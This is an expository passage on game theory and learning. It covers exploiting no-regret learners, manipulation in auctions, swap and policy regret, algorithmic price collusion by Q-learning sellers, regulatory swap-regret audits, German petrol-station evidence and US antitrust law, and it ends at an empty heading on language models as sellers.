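In the games so far, every player adapted to what the others had done. A player who knows how a learner adapts can instead choose moves for what they will teach the learner, and benefit later. The learner's regret can stay close to zero throughout.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a game in which this works. In Hartline's version, the planner chooses the row and receives the first payoff in each cell, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

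| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner earns a positive payoff only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. But a learner who expects Down prefers Mid, and the planner then loses 2.

Suppose first that the planner announces one mixed strategy and keeps to it, and the learner best responds.

| Probability of Up | Learner's best response | Planner's payoff |
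|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Mid | −2 |
| From 1/2 to 1/(1+ε) | Right | 2 − 4 × probability of Up, so at most 0 |
| Above 1/(1+ε) | Left | 0 |

The planner can't get more than 0 this way. That 0 is its commitment value, or Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can earn by committing to one strategy if the opponent best responds and breaks ties in that player's favour. Deng and colleagues proved that a planner can get arbitrarily close to its commitment value against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The planner plays the committed strategy every round, adjusted slightly to avoid ties, and waits for the learner to find the best response.

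### Up for half the rounds, then Down

The planner can do much better against a mean-based learner, which almost never plays an action whose total past payoff is well below the best action's. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 are both mean-based.

The opponent plans to play Up for the first half of the game and Down for the second. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 1,000 rounds, the total that each of the learner's three actions would have earned changes as follows.

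| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (game over) |

The learner plays Left for 550 rounds, gaining 50 and then losing it. It then plays Right for 450 rounds and earns nothing, so its total is 0. No single action would have earned more, so its regret is zero. The planner earns nothing for the first 550 rounds and 2 a round for the remaining 450, which averages 0.9 a round, or $1-\varepsilon$ in general.

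These figures are for a learner that always plays whichever action has done best so far. Multiplicative weights shifts its probabilities gradually, so the planner earns less against it. With the standard step size, the planner earns only about 0.26 a round over 1,000 rounds, but about 0.8 a round over 100,000.

The planner also has to know when the game ends. If it kept playing Down after round 1,000, the learner would switch to Mid, and another 450 rounds would cancel the planner's gain. Going back to Up would be worse, because Right would stay ahead of Left for 4,500 rounds, and the planner would lose 2 in each.

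### What swap regret reveals

The learner played Right in 450 rounds, and the planner played Down in all of them. Mid would have given the learner a payoff of 1 in each of those rounds. Replacing Right with Mid would have gained the learner an average of 0.45 a round, or $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. No replacement for Left would have helped, so this is the learner's entire swap regret.

A learner that minimises swap regret keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it plays Right. That record is empty when the learner first switches to Right, so Mid starts level instead of 450 behind, and it takes the lead almost at once. The learner then moves to Mid, and the planner loses 2 a round for most of the second half.

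The general proof sorts the rounds by the learner's action. Let $\beta_b$ be the share of rounds in which the learner plays $b$, let $\alpha^b$ be the planner's mix of moves in those rounds, and let $u_P$ be the planner's payoff. The planner's average payoff is

$$\sum_b \beta_b\,u_P(\alpha^b,b).$$

If the learner has no swap regret, $b$ is a best response to $\alpha^b$. The planner could then have committed to $\alpha^b$ and received $u_P(\alpha^b,b)$, so this payoff can't exceed the commitment value $V$. The planner's overall payoff is an average of these payoffs across the learner's actions, so it is also at most $V$. In the example, the argument fails for Right because Right is not a best response to Down.

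With a small swap regret $r$, the bound becomes $V+Cr$, where $C$ depends on the game and can be very large. In one of Hartline's examples, the learner loses only $\varepsilon$ by choosing an action that earns the planner 1 instead of 0. The commitment value is 0, but the planner can earn $r/\varepsilon$ a round, which is 0.5 when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $r=0.005$.

Deng and colleagues also found two kinds of game in which ordinary low regret is protection enough. One is any constant-sum game, such as matching pennies. The other is any game in which the learner has only two actions. The only possible replacements are then "always A", "always B" and "exchange A and B", and the gain from exchanging is the sum of the other two gains. (This is why swap regret was twice ordinary regret on the two flipping roads.)

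Calculating how much a planner can extract in general is harder. A mean-based learner's behaviour depends only on its running totals, so the planner has to steer those totals through a space with one dimension per action. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best way to do this. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, cites a 2025 proof that even a near-optimal plan against multiplicative weights is NP-hard to compute. However, a planner can still profit from a plan that is far from optimal.

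### A seller who takes the buyer's whole surplus

The idea of exploiting mean-based learners came from auctions. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) considered a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer. In each round of their example, the buyer values the item at 1/4 with probability 1/2, at 1/2 with probability 1/4, and at 1 with probability 1/4. A fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round, and no other fixed price earns more. This maximum, called the monopoly revenue, is the seller's commitment value.

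Now suppose the buyer runs a separate mean-based learner for each value, with two possible bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 wins nothing and costs nothing. A bid of 1 always wins the item, for which the seller charges nothing in the first half of the game and 1 in the second half.

| Buyer's value | Bids 1 until | Buyer's average gain at this value | Contribution to revenue per round |
|---|---|---|---|
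| 1/4 | two thirds of the way through | 0 | 1/12 |
| 1/2 | the end | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1 | the end | 1/2 | 1/8 |

The seller earns 1/3 a round. Braverman and colleagues showed that by giving the buyer more bids to choose from and timing price rises carefully, the seller can take nearly all of the buyer's average value, which is 1/2 a round here. The same auction works for any distribution of values.

At that point the buyer has no regret, and welfare (the buyer's gain plus the seller's revenue) is almost as high as possible because the item sells in nearly every round, yet the buyer keeps almost nothing. The welfare guarantees for learning bidders also don't ensure that bidders keep much of the welfare. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) proved that no-regret bidders with private values achieve at least 63% of the best possible welfare in first-price auctions,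 where the winner pays its own bid. That guarantee assumes a fixed auction format and covers only the total, which includes the seller's revenue.

### Why private values need a stronger condition

The buyer in the table has only two bids, so at each value it has no swap regret either. The seller still earns more than its commitment value. Applied to each value separately, the earlier proof shows only that the seller can't earn more than it could by committing to a different price for each value, which would give it the full 1/2 a round. The real commitment value is lower because the seller has to set a single price for all values.

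Ordinary regret doesn't compare how the buyer plays at one value with how it plays at another. When its value was 1/2, the buyer gained nothing on average. If it had copied its own behaviour at value 1/4 and stopped buying two thirds of the way through, it would have gained 1/6 a round. Braverman and colleagues constructed a rule that also has no regret relative to how it would have played at any lower value. Against this rule, the seller can't earn more than the monopoly revenue in the long run.

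Games with several stages raise a similar difficulty. A strategy in these games specifies a move for every situation that might arise, and correcting one situation at a time can miss gains from changing the whole plan. Stronger versions of swap regret prevent manipulation in these settings. Zhao reports that the first general algorithm for one such version took exponential time, and that researchers found an efficient one for a related version in 2025.

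Braverman and colleagues argue that a sensible buyer might keep paying 1 for something worth 1/2 because the buyer can't know whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. They also show that if buyers never bid above their value, the seller does best with a first-price auction whose minimum bid falls over time. In the example, a bid of 1/2 always wins, but a bid of 1/4 wins only after the first third of the game. This earns the seller 7/24 a round, between the 1/4 from a fixed price and the 1/3 above. A buyer with value 1 keeps bidding 1/2 to the end because the 1/4 bid earns nothing in the first third, which holds down its total payoff.

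Zhao's paper offers a simpler defence, which works with any no-regret rule. Instead of a separate learner for each value, the bidder has one learner that chooses which share of its values goes with each bid. Take a single buyer facing a price $p_t$ in round $t$. Its strategy is one number, $q_t$, and it buys when its value is in the top share $q_t$ of its distribution. Let $v(q_t)$ be the value at that cutoff. Raising $q_t$ slightly changes the buyer's expected gain at the rate $v(q_t)-p_t$, and the learner treats this rate as its payoff per unit of $q$. If its total regret against never buying is at most $R$, then

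$$\sum_t p_tq_t\ \le\ \sum_t v(q_t)\,q_t+R.$$

The left side is the seller's revenue. Each term $v(q_t)\,q_t$ is what a price of $v(q_t)$ would earn, so it can't exceed the monopoly revenue. The seller therefore earns at most $R$ more in total than the best fixed price would. Zhao extended the argument to many bidders and to sellers who change the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. The free-then-expensive auction meets both conditions, so multiplicative weights is safe from it when the bidder sets up the learning problem this way.

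This defence relies on honest feedback. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026) studies a different manipulation, in which the platform awards the item correctly but overstates the competing bids in its reports. A bidder who believes the reports will conclude that lower bids would have lost, so the regret it calculates can be low even when it is overpaying.

### Users who mislead their own bidding agents

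The planner can also be a learning agent's own user. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied a long series of auctions in which each user tells a software agent what an item is worth to them and lets it bid.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a person bidding directly can do no better than bid their true value. This changes when learning agents bid on people's behalf. When two multiplicative-weights agents had values of 1 and 0.5, the first soon won every auction, at an average price of about 0.27. The losing agent earned nothing from any bid up to 0.5, so its learning did not favor high bids over low ones, and its bids stayed spread out.

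Now suppose a user's true value is 0.4 and the rival's is 0.5. If the user reports 0.4, the agent always loses in the long run, but if the user reports 1, the agent always wins and pays about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction.

Kolumbus and Nisan proved that if the play of two mean-based agents converges in a first-price auction, the agent with the higher value wins and pays about the lower value. Users then have no reason to lie to their agents. With two advertising slots instead of one item, users can gain by lying. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other understates somewhat. Together they keep 89% of the total value, and the auctioneer gets 11% instead of the 31% it would get if both told the truth. Kolumbus and Nisan expect smaller losses in real advertising auctions, which have many more bidders.

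### Working out values from bids

Auction platforms see bids but not what a click is worth to each advertiser. Economists usually infer this by assuming that the bids are in equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assumed only that each advertiser has low regret. For an alternative bid $b'$, let $\Delta P(b')$ and $\Delta C(b')$ be the changes in average clicks and average cost if the advertiser had always bid $b'$. An advertiser with value $v$ per click has regret of at most $r$ exactly when

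$$v\,\Delta P(b')\ \le\ \Delta C(b')+r\qquad\text{for every } b'.$$

An analyst can set limits on $v$ by comparing the advertiser's bids with higher and lower alternatives. Suppose a higher bid would have bought 0.02 more clicks per auction and cost 0.05 more. If the advertiser has no regret, $v$ is at most 2.50 per click. If a lower bid would have lost 0.02 clicks and saved 0.03, $v$ is at least 1.50. Allowing a regret of 0.01 widens the range to between 1 and 3. For a single estimate, the analyst can choose the value that implies the least regret.

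On Microsoft's search advertising data, the method implied that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their values. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) found that methods based on low regret predicted bids on Microsoft's platform better than methods based on equilibrium. Later papers, including those on manipulation, cite the study by Nekipelov and colleagues as evidence that real bidders behave like no-regret learners. But Nekipelov and colleagues found regret close to zero for only some of each advertiser's listings. For most of them, regret was spread well away from zero, which they read as a sign that advertisers were still learning.

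If a seller is steering the bidders, the estimates can be badly wrong even though the bidders have low regret. In the free-then-expensive auction with separate buyers who each have one fixed value, a buyer with value 1/4 wins two thirds of the rounds and pays an average of 1/6 a round. Any value from 1/4 to 1 is consistent with zero regret, and the value with the least regret is 1/2, twice the buyer's true value. For a buyer whose value is 1/2, every value from 1/2 upwards fits equally well. An analyst would conclude that everyone would pay 1/2 and predict revenue of 1/2 a round at that price, but the actual revenue would be 1/4.

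Misreporting causes a different error. The agent given a false value of 1 always outbids a rival whose bids range up to 0.5. If we assume the agent has zero regret, we infer that its value is at least about 0.5, which rules out the user's true value of 0.4.

### Policy regret and its limits

The same example shows how ordinary regret can mislead when opponents respond. Against the rival's recorded bids, the best single bid for someone with a value of 0.4 is 0.4, because it wins the low-priced rounds and avoids the high-priced ones. By that measure, the user should regret exaggerating. But if the agent had bid 0.4 every time, the rival's agent would have learned to outbid it, and the user would have earned nothing.

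Policy regret, which came up earlier with tit-for-tat, takes such responses into account. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the learner's payoff in round $t$, which may depend on all its moves so far through the opponent's reactions. Policy regret per round is

$$\max_a\ \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\bigl[u_t(a,\dots,a)-u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\bigr].$$

No learner can guarantee that its policy regret per round shrinks to zero against every opponent. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives a short proof. A learner has two actions, and A is the one it is more likely to play first. If it does play A first, the opponent gives it a reward of 0 in every later round. Otherwise, the reward is 1 in each of those rounds. The learner's expected policy regret is at least about 1/2 per round, because it can't undo its first move once it discovers the rule. Its ordinary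 regret is zero, because both actions give the same reward in any round after the first.

The guarantee becomes possible if the opponent reacts only to the learner's last $m$ moves. The learner repeats each action for a block of more than $m$ rounds and treats the block's average payoff as a single observation. Only the first $m$ rounds of a block reflect the opponent's reaction to earlier actions. Using blocks slows learning. If a rule's total regret grows as $\sqrt n$, its policy regret when used in blocks grows as $n^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, over a million rounds that is a policy regret of 0.01 per round, compared with a regret of 0.001 per round for the original rule.

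Recent work still limits memory but allows richer comparisons. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) compares the learner with fixed policies that can react to what it has observed, against an opponent who responds to its last $m$ policies. Liu and colleagues also let the comparison strategy change over time. Minimising their measure is a non-convex problem, so the usual no-regret methods don't apply directly. One of their algorithms minimises a simpler linear approximation. In experiments on games such as stag hunt, where both players gain from cooperating, minimising their measures could lead to more cooperative play and higher payoffs.

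But policy regret would not have detected the planner at the start of this section. That planner would have played Up and then Down whatever the learner did, so policy regret equals ordinary regret, which was zero. The same is true of the seller who gave the item away and then charged 1. Both planners chose their moves before the first round, based on the learner's *rule*, and policy regret takes the opponent's plan as given.

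## Pricing algorithms that each optimise and together keep prices high

A planner who exploits a learner gains at the learner's expense, whereas two sellers who adjust their prices to each other can both gain by charging customers more. Buyers aren't players in these games, and a high total payoff for the sellers is bad for buyers, so the price is a better measure of the result.

### The pricing game and the collusion index

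In the simplest pricing game, known as Bertrand competition, two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. Every buyer will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. At equal prices the sellers split the market. If both charge 0.80, each earns 0.40, but either could charge 0.79 and earn 0.79. Either seller can gain by undercutting the other in this way at every price well above zero, so the competitive price is close to zero. Two sellers acting as one would charge the monopoly price of 1.

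Most real products differ a little, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of its customers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a standard model of this kind. Each seller has a cost of 1 per unit, and seller 1 sells

$$q_1=\frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)}+e^{4(2-p_2)}+1},$$

where the 1 in the denominator represents people who buy nothing. They scored the results with a collusion index,

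$$\Delta=\frac{\text{profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit}-\text{competitive profit}},$$

which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Both sellers charge | Profit each | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.78 | 0.322 | 0.87 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 |

A price of 1.78 is two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but it yields 87% of the possible extra profit because profit changes little near the monopoly price. The profit index therefore makes prices look closer to the monopoly price than they are.

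### Q-learning sellers that punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues ran this game between two copies of Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,p)$, one for each situation $s$ and price $p$. Each estimate covers the profit from charging $p$ now plus the discounted profit from then on. After earning a profit of $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, the algorithm updates the single entry it has just used:

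$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\Bigl[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\Bigr].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. At first the algorithms chose prices at random, then gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate. Nobody programmed them to collude, and they couldn't communicate except through their prices.

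In 1,000 runs of the main experiment, the average Δ was 85%. It ranged from 70% to 90% across a wide grid of step sizes and exploration rates. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the sellers put little weight on the future ($\delta=0.35$), it fell to 16%, and about 12 of those 16 points could come from the spacing of the available prices.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single round. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the most profitable cut for that round was to about 1.60, which raised the seller's profit by about 10%. The rival then cut its own price to about 1.54 on average, and in most cases prices took five to seven rounds to recover. A cut from 1.78 reduced the deviating seller's discounted profits by 3–4% on average. Across the main experiment, the cut that raised profit most in a single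 round reduced discounted profits in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both sellers charged even less in the next round, which is hard to explain if prices were just returning gradually to a stable level.

Each seller was doing nearly as well as it could, given how its rival would react. In about half of the runs, both were playing exact best replies to each other's strategies, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. But ordinary regret is calculated with the rival's price fixed at 1.78, and by that measure each seller was giving up about 10% of its profit every round. Ordinary regret also made the better strategy look worse for two tit-for-tat players in the prisoner's dilemma. In a market, though, that regret is useful evidence for anyone trying to protect buyers.

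At the midpoint of the grid, the algorithms took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which is almost a century if prices change every hour. Prices started to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open problem.

### High prices from mistaken estimates

Algorithms can also reach high prices without learning to punish rivals. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared two ways for an algorithm to update its estimates of what each price would earn. If the algorithm learned only from the price it had charged, prices could come close to the monopoly level. If it also worked out what its other prices would have earned, it could price competitively.

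The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this when cooperation stands for a high price and defection for a low one, with the same payoffs as before. Each seller keeps an estimate of what each price earns and always charges the price with the higher estimate. Suppose both start with estimates of 1.5 for the high price and 1.2 for the low one. Both charge the high price, earn 2, and raise their estimate for it. Neither ever tries the low price, so neither discovers that switching to it alone would have earned 3.

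With full feedback, both sellers would see that the low price would have paid 3 and switch to it. They would stay there because the low price would then pay 1 and the high price 0. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) explains the experiments by Asker and colleagues theoretically. When both sellers update all their estimates, they end up at the low price from every starting point, but when they update only the estimate for the price they charged, they can also get stuck at the high price. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) found the same effect in first-price auctions, where bidders who used the highest competing bid to update their estimates paid the auctioneer substantially more.

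More exploration doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because sellers can misread their experiments. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) analyses sellers who vary their prices to estimate demand but don't account for their rivals' experiments. Suppose each of two sellers has no costs and sells $10-2p+p'$ units, where $p$ is its own price and $p'$ is its rival's. Suppose that when either seller tries raising its price by 1, the other's price happens to rise by $\rho$ on average. The first seller then loses $2-\rho$ sales instead of 2, and concludes that its customers care less about price than they do. If both sellers make this mistake, they end up charging $10/(3-\rho)$.

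| Link between experiments, ρ | Price | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 (competitive) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 5.00 (monopoly) | 1 |

Two identical algorithms that don't randomise are an extreme case, since they try the same prices at the same time. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) explains in its review of earlier work that such a pair never produces data on what happens when one seller undercuts the other.

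A simulation in Hartline, Wang and Zhang's *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows how far mistaken estimates can raise prices. It used two Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, which had no memory of past prices and so couldn't punish a price cut. In most runs they settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, whereas the prices in the most profitable equilibrium were 0.50 and 0.55. Their combined profit was 0.291 a round, compared with 0.273 in that equilibrium and a maximum of just under 0.292. That is a Δ of about 0.99, higher than the average in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment.

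In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and colleagues replied to the work on feedback. They argued that the difference lies in how the algorithms explore, and that algorithms that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. Their original experiments support this, since removing the algorithms' memory brought prices close to the competitive level. But the simulation with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 also used random exploration, so random exploration doesn't rule out high prices caused by mistakes. Both mechanisms exist, and the collusion index can't distinguish them, so someone has to cut a price and watch the response to tell which one is keeping prices high.

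### Why the kind of regret matters

Sellers with no regret can still charge high prices if the regret in question is the ordinary kind. Go back to Bertrand competition, and suppose a mediator draws a price each round that both sellers then charge. The mediator uses the distribution

$$P(\text{price}>p)=\frac{1}{e\,p}\qquad\text{for } \tfrac1e\le p<1,$$

with $e\approx2.718$. Prices are therefore never below $1/e\approx0.37$, and the price is exactly 1 with probability $1/e$. The average price is

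$$\frac1e+\int_{1/e}^{1}\frac{1}{e\,p}\,dp=\frac2e\approx0.74.$$

The sellers split the market, so each earns $1/e$. A seller who always charged a fixed price $p$ in this range would win the whole market whenever the mediator's price was higher, and would earn the same, $p\times\frac{1}{ep}=\frac1e$. Neither seller has any ordinary regret, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Buyers in it pay 74% of the monopoly price on average.

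But each seller's swap regret is large. A seller who charged slightly less than the mediator's price every time would win the whole market instead of half, which would double its profit.

If both sellers have no swap regret, the temptation to undercut drives prices down. Suppose that prices come in steps of $1/k$ and that a seller charges the highest price anyone uses. It sells only when its rival charges the same price, and then it gets half the market. If it charged one step less, it would get the whole market in those rounds and earn more, as long as the top price is above $2/k$. If the rival never matches the top price, the seller earns nothing from it and would do better with the lowest price. So no correlated equilibrium can include a price above $2/k$. With 100 price levels, buyers pay at most 0.02.

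Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that some ordinary no-regret rules also lead to competitive prices in this game. If both sellers use mean-based rules such as multiplicative weights, the probability of high prices eventually becomes negligible. However, with 20 price levels, the proof guarantees this only for games of more than about $10^{156}$ rounds, so it doesn't show what happens in a real market.

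The result also depends on both sellers using such rules and on the simple form of competition. Hartline, Wang and Zhang constructed a market with differentiated products in which one seller steers a mean-based rival to high prices for a constant fraction of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet both have vanishing ordinary regret, so a regulator who checked only that measure would approve them both.

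### High prices without threats

Many economists think collusion requires more than high prices. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in also requiring a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes price cuts unprofitable. On this view, if sellers charge high prices without such a scheme, at least one of them must be failing to optimise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* gives a counterexample.

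One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret rule. The other draws its price every round from a fixed distribution, so the learner eventually plays a best response to that distribution in almost every round. The paper shows that even drawing prices uniformly at random keeps prices well above the competitive level, and it finds the best distribution numerically. If prices can take any value between 0 and 1, we can work out this distribution by hand.

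Suppose the fixed seller uses $P(\text{price}>p)=c/p$ for prices from $c$ up to 1. The learner earns $c$ at any price in this range. If it settles just below 1, the fixed seller wins every round in which it draws a lower price, and earns

$$\int_c^1 p\cdot\frac{c}{p^2}\,dp=c\ln\frac1c .$$

This is largest at $c=1/e$, which gives the mediator's distribution from before. The fixed seller then earns $1/e$ as well.

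| Fixed seller's price | Learner's price | Learner earns | Fixed seller earns | Buyers pay on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Just under 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| $P(\text{price}>p)=1/(ep)$ | Just under 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

In the last row, the learner sells in only 37% of rounds, but at nearly the full monopoly price. The fixed seller makes the sale in the other 63%, at an average price of 0.58.

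This result depends on how the learner breaks ties. The learner earns the same at every price from 0.37 to just under 1. If it settled at 0.37, it would win every sale and leave the fixed seller with nothing. The fixed seller can prevent this by moving a little probability to its highest prices, which makes a price just below the top strictly best for the learner. In the paper's example with 100 price levels, every price from 0.36 to 0.98 is tied, and a little extra probability on 0.99 makes 0.98 the learner's only best response. The smaller this extra probability, the longer the learner may take to find that price.

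If the learner has no swap regret, the two algorithms form a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each seller chooses an algorithm, so neither seller can gain by changing its own, apart from amounts that vanish in a long game. The learner is already playing a best response to a fixed distribution. The fixed seller is already earning its commitment value, which is the most anyone can earn against a learner with no swap regret.

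Neither algorithm contains a threat in the usual sense. The fixed seller draws its prices the same way whatever the learner does. The learner doesn't punish its rival, since it lowers its price only if that would have earned it more against the rival's past prices. This adaptability arguably acts as a threat, because the learner would follow the fixed seller's prices down and so make undercutting unprofitable. But any competing seller would also follow a rival's prices down, so a law against that response would ban competition.

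Prices can be high even if the fixed seller doesn't find exactly the right distribution. If it earns an average of $c$ per round by any method, it must charge $c/2$ or more in at least a fraction $c/2$ of the rounds. The learner could have charged $c/2$ throughout and won at least half the market in those rounds, so no regret guarantees the learner at least $c^2/8$ per round on average. That bound is weak (0.017 when $c=1/e$, compared with the actual 0.37), but it shows that a rival can't earn a substantial profit while leaving the learner with nothing.

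### Auditing sellers for swap regret

In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". One answer is to measure a seller's swap regret, which compares its prices with the alternatives while holding its competitors' prices fixed. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed requiring sellers to show from their own data that their swap regret is low. A seller can meet this standard whatever its competitors do, and the regulator doesn't need to see the seller's source code.

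For each round, the seller records the probabilities from which it drew its price, the price itself and the resulting sales. The audit then has four steps:

1. Estimate what each price would have sold, using the same correction that bandit learners apply to payoffs they don't see.
2. For each price the seller used, find the replacement that would have earned the most, and add up the gains.
3. Repeat this for every plausible production cost, and keep the cost that gives the seller the lowest regret.
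4. Add a margin for error, and pass the seller if the total is at most twice the permitted regret $r$.

Swap regret was chosen because ordinary regret can miss collusion when a seller has private information. In the paper's example, the sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as seller 2. This earns it about 0.178 per round, slightly more than any single price would, so it has no ordinary regret. It does have swap regret, because it would have earned about 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

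The audit needs a lot of data. With $k$ price levels, a highest price of $\bar p$, an error probability of $\alpha$, and at least a probability $\underline\pi$ of charging each price in every round, the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

$$T=2\ln\!\Bigl(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\Bigr)\Bigl(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\Bigr)^2\Bigl(\frac1{\underline\pi}+1\Bigr)^2 .$$

With ten prices up to 1, a permitted regret of 0.1, an error probability of 5%, and a seller who picks a price at random in 5% of rounds, the formula gives 6.7 billion rounds, or more than 200 years at one price per second. Picking prices at random more often would reduce this number, but it would also add to the seller's regret.

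*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* removes the requirement that sellers try every price. If a seller never charges some price, the audit assumes it would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it does charge. Sales can't rise with price, so this is the most the seller could have sold, and the estimate is the highest regret consistent with the data. A seller can therefore avoid some prices, but the uncertainty this creates can raise its estimated regret.

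The test still needs too many rounds. In the paper's simulation of Q-learners, estimates from a million rounds were accurate enough to show the pattern of regret. But the formal margin for error at 95% confidence would be about 150, and no seller in that market can earn more than 1 per round, so every seller would have failed the full test. The paper recommends the method for online markets with very frequent sales and leaves a test that needs fewer rounds as an open problem.

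The same simulation showed how sellers with high prices could pass the test. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3, because high prices make more sense for a seller with high costs. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. Without misstating its cost, the algorithm had reached prices that would suit a less efficient firm. The paper suggests investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry, and notes that regulators could require outside software suppliers to log the costs that sellers enter.

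Another objection, based on Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example, is that one unaudited seller can undo the benefit of auditing the other. A learner with no swap regret passes the audit, yet buyers still pay 0.74 if its rival draws prices from the right fixed distribution. Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that this rival would fail its own audit. Its regret is about 0.63 per round, because against a learner who always charges just under 1, it could have earned almost 1 by slightly undercutting. If every seller passes the audit, prices must be competitive.

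This reply is correct, but it makes the audit much more intrusive. The fixed seller doesn't need a learning algorithm or even a computer, so to close the gap, regulators would have to audit sellers who set prices by hand and fail some who merely price badly. As Hartline notes, nobody can distinguish a seller who strategically commits to a high price from one who charges it out of ignorance. Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept that poor optimisers would fail. They argue that this is a small burden because good algorithms are easy to obtain, which is more convincing for a large online retailer than for a corner shop.

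### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how the software affected margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Most of these changes occurred around when the software became widely available.

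Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To deal with this, the researchers used company headquarters' adoption decisions to predict adoption by individual stations. This separates the effect of the software from that of local conditions, provided that headquarters didn't make those decisions in response to the same conditions.

Adoption raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted, according to a 2020 draft of the study. If the software had merely estimated demand better or cut costs, we would expect stations without competitors to benefit too. This suggests that the software weakened competition.

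The results don't show how the higher margins arose. Learned punishments and linked pricing mistakes could both raise margins once two algorithms face each other. The results fit less well with a learner facing a rival that has committed to a suitable price distribution, since that would require only one algorithm. But the rival would have to choose its prices with the learner's response in mind, and there is no reason to think that stations without the software did so.

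### What the law covers

American antitrust law mainly targets agreements. According to the legal review by Hartline, Long and Zhang, recent court decisions require evidence of an express agreement, and tacit collusion alone doesn't violate the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price-fixing. Two firms whose algorithms independently learn to keep prices high therefore probably don't break the law, even if the algorithms punish price cuts.

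Cases involving shared software are easier to bring. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, a company whose software helps landlords set rents. The department alleged that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents, so the case rested on communication through a common supplier. San Francisco banned the use of such software to set rents that same year.

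More recent state laws also focus on coordination. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits both using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade and coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. New York has restricted software that coordinates rents between landlords since December 2025. Neither law directly addresses two sellers who run separate algorithms, share no data except their public prices, and each try to maximise their own profit.

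## Language models as competing sellers

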